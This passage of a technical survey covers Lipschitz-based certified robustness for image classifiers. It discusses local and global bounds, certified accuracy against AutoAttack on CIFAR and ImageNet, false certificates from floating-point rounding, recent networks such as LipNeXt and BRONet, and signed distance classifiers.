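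The disadvantage of local bounds is that they take more computation, because each input requires a new calculation, while a global bound is the same for every input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the general trade-off between global and local certificates. Other local methods directly calculate which scores are possible around an input, without using a Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab and colleagues doubt that local Lipschitz bounds have any advantage over these methods, which can be more accurate for a comparable amount of computation.

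Estimating the local constant from a few nearby inputs avoids the computation, but the estimate may be too low. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use such estimates to detect attacks on ordinary pretrained networks, for which they call numerical Lipschitz bounds "vacuous". If an attacker changes the prediction by moving an image a distance of at most ε, the margin at the new image is at most √2 · L · ε, because the new class had a lower score than the original class at the original image. Rejecting every input with a margin that small therefore catches all successful attacks within ε. With a valid global bound, this is the same as rejecting every input whose certified radius is at most ε.

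With local estimates, the guarantee holds only for inputs where the estimate is large enough. On VGG16, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected every attack that Zhang and colleagues tried within the allowed distance, but only 62% to 82% of these rejections had a valid certificate. At ε = 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. After adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, this fell to 32.2%. Many images were probably too close to a decision boundary of the original network for any bound to certify them at that distance.

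### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

A network's certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test images it classifies correctly under every perturbation within a given radius, and its accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, measured both for BRONet, an image classifier built mainly from orthogonal layers. Each of these layers reverses all vectors in one subspace and leaves vectors perpendicular to it unchanged, so it preserves length.

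The attack was AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attack methods. Each range in the table gives the certified accuracy first and the accuracy under attack second, in percent. CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Size of change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.1 | 54.3 | 41.0 |
| up to 36/255 | 69.9–76.1 | 40.0–47.3 | 29.2–36.3 |
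| up to 72/255 | 55.3–69.7 | 28.7–41.0 | 19.7–31.7 |
| up to 108/255 | 40.4–62.6 | 19.4–35.5 | 12.3–27.5 |

The radii are distances between images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and they are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a change of length 108/255 spread evenly across them alters each by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

On CIFAR-10, the gap grows from 6 percentage points at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports the same pattern for networks that classify every pixel of an image, and gives three reasons. First, the bounds are tight for small changes, but larger radii require networks that are more robust and less accurate. Second, the certificate has to allow for score changes that become less feasible as the radius grows. Third, the attacks may miss some adversarial examples.

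Comparing certified accuracy at one radius with accuracy under attack at twice that radius gives a rough idea of how far the certified radii fall short of the true distances to the nearest adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, about as many images have a certified radius of at least 36/255 (69.9%) as withstand attacks of length 72/255 (69.7%). The figures are also close for CIFAR-100 (40.0% and 41.0%) and Tiny-ImageNet (29.2% and 31.7%). In this range, the certified radius is therefore typically about half the distance at which the attack succeeds. The true distance can only be shorter than the attack's, so the certificates recover at least about half of it. Since orthogonal layers make the product bound nearly tight, most of the remaining gap probably comes from using one constant for all inputs, from directions in which perturbations do little harm, and from attacks that don't find the nearest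 adversarial example.

Comparing the two accuracies also checks the software, because certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack if the certifier is correct. The faulty program that Tobler and colleagues examined clearly fails this check. They warn that someone who chooses a network's initial weights can cause this error even if robust training follows.

A correct program can still issue false certificates because of rounding. The proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation, and the rounded network isn't a Lipschitz function. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier, even though the certifier itself uses exact arithmetic. An attacker who controls the weights can produce such false certificates for ordinary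 test images at standard radii. To fix this, Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how much rounding can change the scores anywhere within the radius.

### The latest figures

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies on most of the standard tests. The table compares its network with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. Extra images come from an image generator, and BRONet used 4 million of them.

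| Network | Parameters (millions) | Extra images | No change | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers (2021) | 21 | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
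| BRONet (2025) | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra images, AOL is still the best at the largest radius, but it has the lowest accuracy on unaltered images.

ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and larger photographs, is harder. The comparison includes LiResNet, a 2023 network whose training loss penalises the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

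| Radius | Network | Parameters | Extra images | No change | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius. Training for the larger radius lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 57.0% to 41.0%. At the smaller radius, BRONet with extra images comes within half a percentage point of LipNeXt, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

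### Tighter bounds or larger margins

Certified accuracy can rise because the bound gets tighter or because the margins grow relative to the bound. Fazlyab and colleagues argue for using tighter bounds during training. If a network's true Lipschitz constant is half its product bound, certification with the product bound requires twice the margin that the true constant would. Training then makes the network flatter than necessary, which can reduce its accuracy. They therefore train with a tighter bound, which for one hidden ReLU layer equals the average of the linear-network norm and the product bound.

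Lai and colleagues put more weight on margins and capacity. A Lipschitz constraint limits how large the margins can be for all images at once. Suppose that two images at distance d belong to different classes and have margins M₁ and M₂. Between them, the lead of the first class over the second has to fall from at least M₁ to at most −M₂, so

M₁ + M₂ ≤ √2 · L · d.

Increasing one margin may therefore reduce the other. Lai and colleagues designed a loss that gradually stops rewarding increases in an image's margin once that margin is large enough. Replacing the standard loss with this one in a small CIFAR-10 network raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77.5% to 76.9%.

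They support the argument with a theorem that gives a lower limit on the average margin loss when a network's capacity is small. They estimate capacity as the average length of an input times L, divided by the desired margin. For CIFAR images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average length is nearly 30, so for L = 1 and a margin of 2 the lower limit is negative, which is too weak to matter here. Their measurements are more convincing, because no training image had a margin above 2, even when they rewarded large margins more strongly.

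The scaling experiments with LipNeXt separate the effect of capacity from that of tightness fairly well, because all its weight matrices are orthogonal and its product bound is 1 at every size. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. A tighter bound can't explain this gain, so it must come from the larger network's capacity. Adding layers helped less. Certified accuracy rose from 22.4% at 8 layers to 26.2% at 32, but only to 26.8% at 128.

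Larger networks also need enough data. Without extra images, the larger LipNeXt in the CIFAR-10 table beats the smaller one at radius 36/255 but does worse at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. Extra images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at the largest radius by 12 points. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the training set added about 5 points, so each further gain of that size takes another doubling.

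By comparison, the choice of layer matters little. Lai and colleagues trained similar networks with seven kinds of layer on CIFAR-10 with extra images. Certified accuracy at radius 108/255 ranged only from 52.2% to 54.5%. Ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their Lipschitz constants reached 54.2%, almost as high as the best orthogonal layers. In LipNeXt, padding the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around stopped a layer from preserving length exactly and lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.6%.

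Among networks that already train with a fairly tight bound, the recent gains thus seem to come mainly from capacity, data and the loss function. These comparisons are weaker evidence of how useful tightness is, because none of the networks has a very loose bound. Hu and colleagues report that even layers that needn't be orthogonal, such as AOL and CPL, become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

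The Lipschitz limit used during training matters, although rescaling the scores afterwards does not change the certificate. Chiron and colleagues trained networks with different limits and found that a limit of about 32 gave the best match between confidence and accuracy. For a network trained with a limit of 1, multiplying the finished scores by 1.85 gave the best match. The two numbers differ mainly because the network with the limit of 1 was much less accurate. A strict limit prevents the scores from changing quickly between nearby images of different classes, and rescaling the scores afterwards does not correct the resulting errors.

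### Why ordinary networks get small radii

Applying a tighter bound after ordinary training rarely gives useful radii, because no valid certified radius can exceed the true distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues show this for ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, on a CIFAR-10 image where its margin is 10.2. The margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so even a perfect bound could not certify the smallest standard radius, 36/255 ≈ 0.14. A network with Lipschitz constant at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

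A margin that falls by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07 decreases at an average rate of about 146, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is at least 146/√2 ≈ 103, and no valid global bound can be lower than that. Fazlyab and colleagues reward distance in the input space directly because ordinary training increases the score margin without controlling how quickly the scores change near the boundary.

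Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by changing the classifier. It runs the original network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and predicts the class that the network returns most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a suitable transformation of each class's frequency has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ for any original network. But each prediction takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

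### When the certificate equals the true distance

For some classifiers, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score F, and F has Lipschitz constant 1, then |F(x)| is a certified radius. It equals the true distance if |F| falls at rate 1 along some path from x to the boundary. Brau and colleagues call these signed distance classifiers, because F is the distance to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other.

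For example, F(x) = ‖x‖ − 1 separates the inside of the unit circle from the outside. At (3, 0) the score is 2, and the nearest point of the circle, (1, 0), is at distance 2. At the centre the score is −1, and every point of the circle is at distance 1.

The gradient of a signed distance has length 1 almost everywhere, so one way to build such a classifier is to give its score a gradient of constant length 1. Brau and colleagues note that for smooth scores this guarantees the true distance near the boundary. Farther away, the score can differ from the true distance. For example, a score on the real line could equal x up to x = 2, fall from 2 to 1 between x = 2 and x = 3, and then rise again with slope 1. Every slope is 1 or −1, and the only boundary point is x = 0. At x = 3 the score is 1, so the certified radius is 1, but the true distance to the boundary is 3.

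This requirement also restricts the choice of activation function. Anil and colleagues' linearity theorem implies that a norm-constrained ReLU network can meet it only if its decision boundary is flat (a straight line when there are two inputs). Networks with sorting or absolute-value activations can also meet it with bent boundaries.
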